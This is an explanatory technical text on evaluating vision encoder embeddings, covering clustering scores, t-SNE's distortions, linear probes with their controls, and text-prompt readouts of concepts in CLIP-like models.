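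| Grouping of the 100 photos | Accuracy after pairing | NMI | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| By animal | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| By setting | 80% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Every photo on its own | 2% | 0.26 | 0 |

The last grouping is useless, but it scores almost as high on NMI as the grouping by setting, because many small clusters always appear to reduce uncertainty about the labels. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the score expected by chance for clusters and classes of the same sizes, which is why Lowe and colleagues chose it. However, AMI doesn't correct for the lawn, so the grouping by setting keeps almost all of its score.

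Nearest-centroid error needs labels from the start. We average the embeddings of each class on one set of images, assign every image in a second set to the nearest average, and count the mistakes. For two classes with averages $m_1$ and $m_2$, an image $x$ goes to the first class when

$$2\,x \cdot (m_1 - m_2) > \lVert m_1 \rVert^2 - \lVert m_2 \rVert^2$$

so this is already a simple linear classifier, and a low error is evidence that the class is decodable more than that it forms a tight cluster. It does badly when a class consists of several distant clumps, because the average may then fall in an empty region between them.

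### Shuffled labels, raw pixels and an untrained encoder

A score needs to be compared with the score expected by chance. The simplest way to estimate the chance score is to shuffle the labels among the images, recompute the score, and repeat many times. The chance score is not always zero. With two equal classes and two clusters, the best pairing of clusters with classes always gives an accuracy of at least 50%. With many classes, the silhouette for shuffled labels tends to be slightly negative, because $b(i)$ is the smallest of many nearly equal average distances.

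*Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) used this test on language models, with 1,000 shuffles. It measured how differently two classes of sentences spread out in the feature space. For hateful and other tweets, the difference was 0.416 in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.492 in the older model BERT. Although BERT's difference was larger, about 13% of shuffles would match it by chance, compared with 2.5% for GPT-OSS-20B's.

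Raw pixels serve as a baseline for groupings that need no encoder. If photos of ships cluster in pixel space because they are mostly blue, the same cluster in CLIP's features is weak evidence of anything CLIP learned. A second baseline, an untrained encoder with the same architecture and random weights, tests for clusters that the architecture produces without training. This baseline is especially important for raw similarities because of the narrow cone. Lowe and colleagues tried both baselines and found that the clusters had negligible agreement with the labels on all their datasets, so the clusters they found in trained encoders come from training.

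### What frozen encoders score

Lowe and colleagues tested encoders trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes, one type with the labels and four types without. They clustered 26 datasets with standard algorithms and averaged the AMI. They included no CLIP model, and they left out DINOv2 because its training data contain the same kinds of images as all the usual test sets. CLIP's web images raise the same problem, since a model that clusters photos of aircraft well may have trained on thousands of similar ones.

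Encoders trained without labels scored about 10 points below those trained with labels on datasets close to ImageNet. These averages exclude MAE, which did much worse. The label-free encoders scored about 4 points higher than the others on datasets far from ImageNet, such as satellite images and tumour tissue. When the researchers fine-tuned the label-free encoders on ImageNet's classes, their scores rose by 11 points on ImageNet-like data and fell by nearly 6 on the distant datasets. Training on class labels therefore makes features cluster more by those classes and somewhat less by other groupings.

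The labels also have to match how the features divide the images. On iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal photos, the clusters explained most of the variation in broad labels such as kingdom, but at most 10% of the variation in species labels. For photos of house numbers, the clusters seemed to follow the colour and font of the digits more than the identity of the middle digit, which is the official label.

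Lowe and colleagues also tested how much the background contributes, using altered versions of the nine-class photos. The table gives the AMI, in per cent, for encoders with the same ViT-B architecture. MoCo-v3, like DINO, learns from images alone.

| Encoder | Original photo | Object replaced by background texture | Object on a background from its own class | Object on a random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
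| Trained with labels | 61 | 27 | 66 | 51 |
| MoCo-v3 | 62 | 23 | 65 | 44 |
| DINO | 72 | 25 | 73 | 61 |
| MAE, averaged patches | 44 | 9 | 25 | 15 |

The clusters agree with the object labels well above chance even when the object is removed, because certain objects tend to appear in certain places. MoCo-v3 and the encoder trained with labels score equally well on the original photos, so an ordinary clustering score on those photos doesn't distinguish them, but random backgrounds lower MoCo-v3's score more.

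Gadetsky and colleagues offer evidence for CLIP itself from 26 datasets. Their method, TURTLE, uses the features and the number of classes, but no labels or class names. It starts with a provisional grouping of the images, fits a linear classifier to it, and adjusts the grouping so that the classifier can separate the groups by a wider margin. A penalty prevents it from putting every image into one group. The researchers pair the groups with the true classes only at the end.

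With CLIP features alone, TURTLE roughly matched the average accuracy of CLIP's own zero-shot classifier, which uses the class names. The best version beat it on 13 of the 26 datasets. Adding DINOv2's features raised the average to between 4 and 9 points above zero-shot, depending on the CLIP model, and gave 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Ordinary k-means on the same combined features did worse than TURTLE wherever the researchers compared them. The grouping that matches human labels therefore often has a wide linear margin even when overall distances favour a different grouping.

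TURTLE's accuracy varied greatly between datasets. With a small CLIP model and DINOv2, it reached 99.7% on 102 kinds of flower but only 32.6% on models of car, where a method that started from the class names got 62.1%. The widest margins may separate the car photos by body type or viewing angle instead of by exact model. Across the 26 datasets, TURTLE's accuracy with CLIP features correlated strongly (0.87) with that of a linear probe trained on all the labels.

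These figures don't show how CLIP ranks against encoders trained on images alone. DINOv2 adds useful groupings to CLIP's, yet CLIP scored higher than both DINOv2 and DINOv3 in Herzog and Wang's search for dogs and cats by photo. The encoders also differ in size and training data, so even a direct comparison of their cluster scores would not isolate the effect of training with captions.

### How t-SNE makes a plot

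To plot vectors with hundreds of entries in two dimensions, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) keeps neighbouring vectors close together. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) describe the algorithm and then analyse it in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*.

First, t-SNE turns the distances $d_{ij}$ between images into probabilities. For image $i$, the probability of picking image $j$ as its neighbour is

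$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ is different for each image. The user sets the perplexity, often 30, and t-SNE adjusts $\sigma_i$ until the probabilities spread over about that many neighbours. An image in a sparse region therefore gets a larger width than one in a dense region. t-SNE then averages the probabilities in the two directions, so that each pair of images has a single value $P_{ij}$.

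Next, it gives every image a random position $y_i$ in the plane and computes similar probabilities there:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

Finally, t-SNE moves the positions step by step to reduce the mismatch $\sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij} \log (P_{ij}/Q_{ij})$. For the first few hundred steps, it multiplies all $P_{ij}$ by a constant. This step, called early exaggeration, pulls neighbours into tight clumps with empty space between them.

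### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Bergam and colleagues show that adding a constant $C$ to all squared distances leaves the plot unchanged. The proof is short:

$$\frac{\exp(-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2)} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)} = P_{j|i}$$

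The extra factor cancels, so the same widths give the same probabilities. The later steps of t-SNE use only these probabilities, so t-SNE produces the same picture if it starts from the same positions.

Suppose two groups of images have squared distances of 1 within a group and 9 between groups. The distances are 1 and 3, so the silhouette is $(3-1)/3 \approx 0.67$. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to $\sqrt{1001} \approx 31.64$ and $\sqrt{1009} \approx 31.76$, which lowers the silhouette to about 0.004 but leaves the t-SNE plot the same. t-SNE also ignores the overall scale, so we can shrink both versions to vectors of length 1, like CLIP's embeddings, without changing the plot. The plots are therefore identical, even though the similarities within and between groups are 0.94 and 0.50 in the first version and 0.500 and 0.496 in the second.

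Real data can have such a constant. If we give each image a large component in a direction where no other image has one, all squared distances grow by the same amount. Independent noise spread over many dimensions has nearly the same effect. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the constant can therefore help t-SNE reveal groups that noise would otherwise hide. However, the plot doesn't show how large the noise was compared with the differences between groups.

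For any dataset with a well-defined silhouette score and any factor between 0 and 1, the general theorem shows that there is another dataset whose silhouette is that fraction of the original and whose possible t-SNE plots are exactly the same. Even a plot with a perfect silhouette of 1 can come from data with a silhouette arbitrarily close to 0. The researchers built a weakly clustered counterpart to a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and the two t-SNE plots were almost impossible to tell apart. The counterpart still has structure because it keeps the order of all the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours. But cells in the same group are only slightly closer to each other than to cells in other groups.

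Many people first compress the data with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. This breaks the exact invariance, but Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouettes. UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE, also drew qualitatively the same picture for the blood cells and their twin. This makes one piece of advice from Lowe and colleagues risky here. They recommend reducing features to about 50 dimensions with UMAP before clustering, and found that a silhouette computed there tracks agreement with the labels better than one in the original space. That helps with finding groups, but the full-space silhouette is the one that describes how far apart the groups are in the features. (Lowe and colleagues add that silhouettes tracked the labels poorly for untrained networks.)

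A t-SNE plot can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in two groups in a 2,000-dimensional space, and t-SNE showed the groups as separate. They then added one point at the overall average. In so many dimensions, this point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two groups merged in the plot. t-SNE also tends to place points that are far from everything else in or beside an existing group, so an unusual image may look like an ordinary member of a class.

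### When separate groups do appear

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) also prove a result in t-SNE's favour in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*. With high probability, t-SNE with early exaggeration will show all the groups in a dataset if distances within each group are nearly equal, as in a round cloud of points in many dimensions, and distances between groups are somewhat larger. A group counts as visible if its points in the plot are at most half as far from each other as from points outside it.

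t-SNE can separate groups that are close together compared with their size. For round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, the distance between centres only has to grow like $d^{1/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, while the radius of each cloud grows like $d^{1/2}$. With 768 dimensions, $d^{1/4}$ is about 5 and $d^{1/2}$ is about 28. So t-SNE can correctly reveal groups whose silhouette is close to 0, and separate islands in a plot of CLIP features may well reflect real groups, although the plot isn't enough to establish how strong those groups are.

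Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked both conditions on seven datasets with known clusters, two synthetic and five real, and none met both. They also describe five large datasets, from sources such as forest radar and particle physics, whose neighbourhood graphs contain clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show. On the three smallest, neither changing the perplexity nor improving the optimisation helped. Another method showed the clusters clearly but scored worse on t-SNE's objective, so the problem was the objective itself. None of these datasets consisted of CLIP features, so the conditions would need to be checked separately for those.

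### Silhouettes of medical images

McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) used t-SNE plots and silhouettes in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* to find out why vision-language models fail at diagnosis. They tested LLaVA, Gemma 3 and their medical versions, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on four yes-or-no tasks: brain tumours in MRI scans, pneumonia in chest X-rays, skin cancer, and breast cancer in tissue samples. Each task had 50 positive and 50 negative images. The researchers reasoned that the failure might start in the image encoder if the two classes overlapped in its features, and that the fault would more likely lie in the language model if they were separate.

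Brain scans had the highest silhouette scores, averaging 0.10 across the models, and were the easiest task. Chest X-rays scored only 0.026, and skin images came in between. McLaughlin and colleagues interpret the low chest X-ray score as a weak signal in the encoder, and conclude that some failures come from weak visual features and others from later reasoning.

A silhouette of 0.026 shows that diagnosis is not among the main ways these X-rays differ. Two patients with pneumonia are hardly more alike in the feature space than a patient with pneumonia and a healthy one, which is unsurprising if age, body shape and position affect the image more than pneumonia does. K-means would therefore be unlikely to separate the X-rays by diagnosis.

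A low silhouette does not mean that the diagnosis is missing from the features, because a linear classifier can separate classes almost perfectly even when their silhouette is low. One example is two classes of vectors with 768 entries, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1, whose class averages are 6 apart along one direction. The typical distance is $\sqrt{2 \times 768} \approx 39.2$ within a class and $\sqrt{2 \times 768 + 36} \approx 39.6$ between classes. The silhouette is about 0.01, lower than for the X-rays, yet a linear classifier using the right direction would misclassify only about one vector in 700. Real features are less evenly spread, and finding that direction takes labelled examples.

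McLaughlin and colleagues don't state whether they computed the silhouettes from the full features or from the positions in the t-SNE plot. A silhouette of 0.10 would be substantial for high-dimensional features but would mean heavily overlapping groups in a plot. McLaughlin and colleagues also report no probe that could test whether the diagnosis is decodable, and no shuffled-label baseline, so it is unclear whether 0.026 on 100 images is more than chance.

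The order of the silhouettes doesn't quite match the order of the models' accuracy either. When asked to answer in one word, MedGemma was right on 70% of the X-rays, averaged over six ways of asking, but on only 58% of the skin images, which had the higher silhouettes. On the X-rays, its accuracy rose from 56% to 75% when the researchers listed "No Pneumonia" first instead of second. The encoder processes the image without the question, so its features, and any clusters in them, were the same in both cases.

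McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that weak clustering of the brain scans may contribute to LLaVA's refusals to answer. On those scans, LLaVA refused 66.5% of the time when the prompt allowed a free-form answer, and never when the prompt ended with "Answer in one word".

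## Reading concepts out with linear probes

The chest X-rays that McLaughlin and colleagues tested barely cluster by diagnosis, but a readout might still recover the diagnosis from their features. Researchers usually check this by training a linear probe on the frozen features of labelled images. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who introduced it in 2016 to measure how well each layer of an image network separates the classes.

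### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a property has $K$ possible values, such as ten colours. The probe has a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each value, and it turns the features $x$ of an image into probabilities:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot x + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j \cdot x + b_j)}$$

Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the correct values, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe then predicts the value with the highest score $w_k \cdot x + b_k$. For a continuous property, such as an object's position, researchers fit a linear regression instead and report $R^2$, the share of the property's variation that the regression predicts.

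A probe's accuracy is informative only on new images. A yes-or-no probe on 768 features has 769 adjustable numbers, so it can fit any labelling of up to 769 training images perfectly, unless the images line up in a special way. If trained on 100 X-rays, it would reach 100% accuracy on them even with random labels. Accuracy on new images also needs a baseline for comparison. The simplest is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

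### From tight clusters to a working probe

Assigning an image to the nearest class average is a linear rule for two classes, and it stays linear for any number of them. The squared distance from an image $x$ to the average $m_k$ of class $k$ is

$$\lVert x - m_k \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,m_k \cdot x + \lVert m_k \rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so the class with the nearest average is the one with the highest value of $2\,m_k \cdot x - \lVert m_k \rVert^2$. This is a linear probe with $w_k = 2m_k$ and $b_k = -\lVert m_k \rVert^2$.

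Suppose every image lies within distance $r$ of its own class average, and any two averages are more than $2r$ apart. Each image is then more than $r$ from every other average, so the nearest-average rule, which is linear, makes no mistakes. Tight, well-spaced clusters therefore guarantee that a linear probe for the class exists, and training on enough labelled examples will normally find one. The reverse doesn't hold, since two classes with a silhouette of 0.01 can still be almost perfectly decodable.

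### Four clusters and a question no linear rule can answer

The guarantee covers only the labels that define the clusters. Suppose an encoder places pictures of simple shapes in four tight clusters at the corners of a square:

| Picture | Colour coordinate $c$ | Shape coordinate $s$ | "Red square or blue circle"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Red circle | 1 | -1 | no |
| Blue square | -1 | 1 | no |
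| Blue circle | -1 | -1 | yes |

The sign of $c$ gives the colour and the sign of $s$ gives the shape, so both are linearly decodable. For the last column, a linear probe would need a score $w_1 c + w_2 s + b$ that is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". The scores for the red square and the blue circle, which are both "yes", add up to $2b$, so $b$ would have to be positive. The scores for the other two pictures, which are both "no", also add up to $2b$, so $b$ would have to be negative. Since $b$ can't be both, no linear probe can decode the last column from $c$ and $s$.

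A linear probe can get three of the four corners right. The rule $c + s > 1$ gives "yes" only for the red square, so it misclassifies only the blue circle, and its accuracy is 75% if the clusters are equally large. Shrinking each cluster, even to a single point, doesn't help, because the "yes" pictures form two clusters at opposite corners and their average is at the midpoint of the four corners, as is the average of the "no" pictures. A nonlinear probe that can multiply $c$ by $s$ can get all four corners right.

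The same limit applies to additive embeddings with any number of dimensions. If an embedding is a sum of a colour part and a shape part, then

$$z_{\text{red square}} + z_{\text{blue circle}} = z_{\text{red circle}} + z_{\text{blue square}}$$

because both sides contain each colour and each shape once. Any linear score must then have the same total on the two sides, which is impossible if both scores on the left are positive and both on the right are negative. "Red square" alone is decodable, since a straight line can cut off one corner.

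CLIP's embeddings aren't perfectly additive. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tested scenes with many green spheres and red cubes, some of which also contained a red sphere. The red sphere's colour and shape both occur elsewhere in the scene, so a plain sum of parts gives little sign of it. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings could still detect such objects, but matching the images with captions failed to do so.

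### Controls for what the probe learns

A probe learns from labels, so a high score may come partly from the probe as well as from the features. One common check is to shuffle the labels and train again. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) shuffled the training labels of a thousand classes and left the test labels unchanged. Accuracy was between 0.02% and 0.20% in every layer, compared with a chance level of 0.1% and a threshold of 0.3%.

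The shuffled-label test confirms that the procedure scores at chance when there is nothing to learn. The paper also treats this as evidence that the probes don't exploit spurious correlations, but the test can't show that. Shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything in the image, including the background, so a probe that recognises dogs by the lawn would also fall to chance.

Shuffling labels is a more informative test when it preserves the structure that a flexible probe might exploit. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) used this test on its most powerful probe, which can give different moments of a video different weights. The labels marked whether the events in a video were physically plausible. The paper shuffled them only within each matched pair or scene, which kept the balance of labels in each one the same, and accuracy still fell towards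 chance.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control that a probe can learn. They worked with language models, where a typical probe predicts a word's part of speech. In the control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. The only way to do well on new sentences is to recognise the word and remember its label. They define

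$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The equivalent for images is to give every image of an object class the same randomly chosen colour label. If a probe scored 90% on the true colours and 85% on the random ones, its selectivity would be 5 points, and most of the 90% could come from memorising colours by class. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when selectivity is low, we can't tell what the probe has exploited. Low selectivity doesn't show that the property is missing from the features.

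Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on parts of speech. This is a reason to limit a probe's capacity, for example by keeping it linear. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the features. A probe that has to memorise needs a longer description, so it scores worse on this measure even when its accuracy is high.

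Low selectivity can partly reflect good features. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the features also contribute to the control score. A probe can only remember a word's label if the features identify the word. For images, the control score similarly rises with how well the features separate object classes.

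The control also needs the same items to appear in training and testing. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned each question about an image its own random answer letter from A to D. Memorizing these letters doesn't help a probe on new questions, so its selectivity should be close to its ordinary accuracy minus the 25% expected by chance.

### Inferring an attribute from the object's class

A probe can predict an attribute that the features don't represent at all, as long as they identify the object. Let $m_1, \dots, m_K$ be the averages of $K$ object classes, and give each class any number $y_k$ we like. The probe would need

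$$w \cdot m_k + b = y_k \quad \text{for every class } k$$

With $d$ features, this is $K$ equations with $d + 1$ unknowns. They have a solution whenever $K \leq d+1$ and the averages are in general position, meaning that no average is a combination of the others with weights that add up to 1. With 768 features and 700 object classes, a probe can therefore learn any division of the classes into two groups, true or random, provided the clusters are tight enough. (The four corners of the square are an exception because four points in a plane are too many.)

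A probe trained on grey photographs of bananas and strawberries can learn to label bananas "yellow" and strawberries "red". It would learn the opposite just as easily if we swapped the labels. Researchers therefore test the probe on classes it wasn't trained on. For instance, it might have to predict the colour of lemons, where memorising the colour assigned to each training class doesn't help.

Holding out classes doesn't remove other cues that occur with the attribute. Theodoridis and colleagues controlled for these by rendering street scenes in a driving simulator, in sets that were identical except for one concept, such as whether a pedestrian was present, so the rest of the scene couldn't help the probe. In all six small vision-language models they tested, the presence of an object was linearly decodable from the middle of the image encoder to the last layer of the language model. None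 of the models represented an object's orientation along a single direction.

### The same probe on an untrained encoder

We may also learn nothing about the encoder's training from a successful probe. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from a known theorem about random features. If a network with random weights produces enough features, a linear combination of them can approximate any sufficiently smooth property of the input as closely as we like.

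One simulation tested how many features an untrained network needs for a linear probe to succeed. A fixed random function turned two hidden numbers into 256 inputs for a small network, and a linear probe was used to recover the two numbers from the network's output. When the network was about 100 units wide, the probe worked almost perfectly even with random weights. Real encoders have hundreds of features, so researchers should run the same probe on an untrained copy of the encoder and attribute only the difference in probe performance to training.

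Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the prediction in reverse, from the two hidden numbers to the features, to measure how much of the features' total variation the numbers explain. At a width of 1,024, the share in networks trained to represent the numbers was 0.99 with a strong penalty on large weights and 0.78 without it. In the random network, it was about 0.2. The ordinary probe had an $R^2$ of almost 1 in all three.

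A high probe score therefore doesn't tell us how much of the features' variance a property accounts for. In the earlier example of two classes whose averages are 6 apart in 768 dimensions, the difference between the classes contributes $3^2 = 9$ of the total variance of $768 + 9$, or about 1%, yet a probe can separate them almost perfectly. In pretrained vision transformers, Kutluozen and colleagues found more structure than random features would give, but the properties they probed were far from dominating the features.

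### The colour of a grey banana

Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, combined several of these controls. They asked whether an encoder's features reveal an object's usual colour when the image is grey. A probe that predicts "yellow" for a grey banana can't be getting the colour from the pixels.

The researchers collected 708 object classes with up to five images each, and gave each class one of ten colours, taken mainly from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. White was the most common colour, with 99 classes, so always guessing white is right for $99/708 = 13.98\%$ of classes. Wikidata supplied so many Pokémon characters that they limited them to 50 classes.

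The researchers converted the images to grey and then evened out the brightness in each one, because yellow things tend to be brighter than blue ones. They averaged the patch features in every layer of five encoders of similar size, and trained a separate linear probe for each layer. They split the classes into five parts, trained the probe on four, and used it to predict the colours of the classes in the fifth, so the test objects never appeared in the training data. For each test class, they averaged the probabilities over its images to get one prediction.

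| Encoder | Accuracy on grey images, best layer | 95% interval | Drop from colour images, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 41.5% | 38.4–44.6 | 34.9 |
| SigLIP | 42.4% | 37.7–47.2 | 39.5 |
| DINOv2 | 43.8% | 37.0–50.7 | 32.8 |
| ViT-MAE | 40.3% | 35.3–45.4 | 35.3 |
| Swin-V2 | 40.2% | 35.8–44.6 | 37.1 |

All five encoders score far above the baseline. Taking the best layer raises the scores slightly, but not enough to explain a gap of more than 25 points. The intervals overlap, so the table can't be used to rank the encoders. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions that often mention colours, but the other three did about as well without captions, so the ability doesn't depend on language. Larger versions of DINOv2 did better, with scores rising from 41.8% to 48.0%. Without the brightness correction, those scores were 46.2% and 51.8%, which suggests that brightness added about 4 points.

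Some trace of the original colour might survive even this correction. To check, Chen and colleagues used Visual-CounterFact, which pairs photographs with recoloured versions, such as a blue strawberry, and turned both versions grey. A probe for the altered colour, such as the strawberry's blue, stayed close to its baseline. Probes for the object's usual colour performed well above their baselines on both versions, with similar curves across layers. The signal therefore comes from the kind of object, not from leftover colour in the pixels.

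To test how closely the colour signal follows object recognition, the researchers trained a second probe to identify the object, this time holding out one image per class, since a probe can't identify a class missing from its training data. The two probes' accuracies rose together across layers in all five encoders. This is fairly weak evidence of a link, because many properties become easier to decode in deeper layers. Colour accuracy also dropped in the last layers of several encoders while object recognition kept improving.

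A better test compares the two probes on the same objects, checking whether the colour probe predicts "green" when the object probe mistakes a lemon for a lime. In the later layers of every encoder except ViT-MAE, the predicted colour matched the usual colour of the predicted object about 55–65% of the time. This is higher than the 40–44% accuracy for the true colours, as we would expect if the colour probe tends to give an image that resembles another object that object's colour.

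These results support the claim that an object's usual colour is linearly decodable from grey images, even for classes left out of the probe's training. They don't establish that the encoder stores the fact that lemons are yellow. A probe trained on lettuce, spinach and cabbage can label broccoli green because its features resemble those of other vegetables, even if nothing in the encoder links broccoli with green. Holding out whole groups, such as all vegetables, would help distinguish stored colour associations from this kind of resemblance. Chen and colleagues don't claim that colour is decodable independently of the object, and they treat texture, material and similar cues as part of what they study.

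### How further training changes the readout

The same study followed three encoders into vision-language models whose developers had trained the encoders further. These were the CLIP encoders in Molmo and mPLUG-Owl and the SigLIP encoder in PaliGemma. The table shows probe accuracy on grey images in the best layer. The last row of each group is for the language model, where Chen and colleagues averaged the vectors at the image positions.

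| Property and location | CLIP and Molmo | CLIP and mPLUG-Owl | SigLIP and PaliGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, original encoder | 43.9% | 43.0% | 43.3% |
| Colour, encoder after further training | 36.8% | 30.8% | 42.9% |
| Colour, inside the language model | 42.7% | 40.6% | 43.2% |
| Object, original encoder | 65.0% | 64.4% | 73.3% |
| Object, encoder after further training | 26.2% | 7.0% | 71.5% |
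| Object, inside the language model | 59.7% | 57.5% | 69.9% |

After further training, the object probe's accuracy in mPLUG-Owl's encoder fell from 64.4% to 7.0%, but a probe inside the language model reached 57.5%. The language model receives the image only through this encoder, so the object information must have passed through the encoder in a form that a linear probe on averaged patches could hardly read. Most of the recovery happened in the module that connects the encoder to the language model. Chen and colleagues call the change in the encoder reformatting, as opposed to removal.

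PaliGemma's encoder barely changed, so further training doesn't always have this effect. A probe result for public CLIP weights may be badly wrong for the CLIP encoder inside a particular chatbot. A low score may only mean that the probe has the wrong form.

Chen and colleagues also asked the three models for the object's typical colour. Molmo was right for 44.5% of classes, mPLUG-Owl for 25.6% and PaliGemma for 4.1%, although the probe results inside the three language models were nearly equal. PaliGemma would have scored higher by always answering "white", so the wording of the question or the format of the answer may be part of the problem. Chen and colleagues caution that such answers reflect the model's priors and habits of phrasing as well as visual information.

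### Text prompts in place of labels

With a CLIP-style model, we can score images for a concept without any labelled examples. We embed a word such as "spiky" with the text encoder and measure how similar each image's embedding is to it. This readout isn't fitted to any images, so it can't overfit to their quirks. However, it relies on the text embedding of "spiky" pointing in a direction that separates spiky images from others, and the score may also respond to many other properties.

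Some mixing between concepts is unavoidable when there are many of them. Suppose there are $k$ properties with $n$ values each, and every prompt's score must depend only on whether its own concept is present. Uselis and colleagues prove that the embedding needs at least $1 + k(n-1)$ dimensions. Ten properties with a hundred values each would need 991, more than the 512 or 768 that many CLIP models have.

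*Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* (Zang, Yun and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily prompts can mislead. Earlier work added descriptions to class names, as in "California Gull, which has a long, black tail", and took the best-matching descriptions as CLIP's reasons for choosing a class. Zang and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random ones, and then removed the class names. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent for three of their nine datasets.

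| Prompt | ImageNet | Food | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 71.6 | 91.8 | 63.1 |
| Name and suitable descriptions | 75.0 | 92.4 | 63.5 |
| Name and random descriptions | 70.1 | 91.6 | 62.1 |
| Suitable descriptions only | 22.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 |

When a prompt combines a class name with a description, the name accounts for nearly all of the prompt's similarity score with an image. If the text embedding is roughly a sum of a name part and a description part, the similarity is also roughly a sum, so a good match with "California Gull" can raise the score of any description attached to it. A prompt that describes the tail can therefore score highly even when the bird's tail is hidden.

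Zang and colleagues don't conclude that CLIP lacks visual concepts. Some descriptions, such as "a nocturnal bird", refer to properties that a photograph can't show. Zang and colleagues selected descriptions without class names that CLIP could recognise in images, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting scores. The classifier reached 83.4% accuracy on birds. For correctly classified images, human annotators judged that 67.3% of the most heavily weighted concepts described the image.

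When the researchers picked concepts at random from a language model's proposals, accuracy was still 68.5%, but only 24.2% of the top concepts fitted the image. Each text score is a linear measurement of the embedding, and a classifier can use a few hundred of them whatever the words mean, so good classification doesn't show that the words are accurate.

In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) trained a language model to write descriptions of each class, rewarding it for high average similarity between the descriptions and that class's images. For CLIP on a dataset of flowers, the new descriptions raised accuracy from 63.3% with standard prompts to 73.7%. About 45% of them contained no information about the flower, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by its name. Of the informative ones, 64% gave facts that aren't about the flower's appearance, such as where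 it grows. Captions on the web often contain such phrases, so a text may have high similarity to an image because it resembles the captions of similar images, even if it names nothing visible in this one.

### Writing an embedding as a short list of words

SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, introduced, tests many words together. It tries to rebuild an image embedding from a small number of them. The vocabulary contains 10,000 common single words and 5,000 two-word phrases from web captions. To deal with the modality gap, the method subtracts the average image from the image embedding and the average word from each word embedding, and rescales the results to length 1. If $z$ is the resulting image vector and the columns of $C$ are the word vectors, SpLiCE finds the weights $w$ that minimise

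$$\lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_k w_k \qquad \text{with all } w_k \geq 0$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most weights at zero, leaving a typical image with 5 to 20 words. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because it's unclear what "minus tiger" would mean.

The method assumes that embeddings are additive. To test this, the researchers put two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas and approximated the embedding of the result with a weighted sum of the two original embeddings. The best weights for ImageNet photos were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and the cosine similarity between the sum and the real embedding was 0.76. This leaves $1 - 0.76^2$, or about 42%, of the squared length unexplained. The 0.76 also needs a baseline, because the embeddings lie in a narrow cone, where even unrelated images are fairly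 similar. And the test used two separate pictures, so it doesn't show that the colour and shape of one object combine additively.

Bhalla and colleagues found that embeddings rebuilt by SpLiCE kept much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy but were poor copies of the originals, often no closer than reconstructions from random vectors. They suggest that SpLiCE captures the meaning and leaves out "noise". But the accuracy may also have survived because zero-shot classification uses only the part of the embedding that lies along differences between caption embeddings, and SpLiCE builds its copies from text embeddings. The discarded part may be noise or contain visual information that a trained probe or a language model could use.

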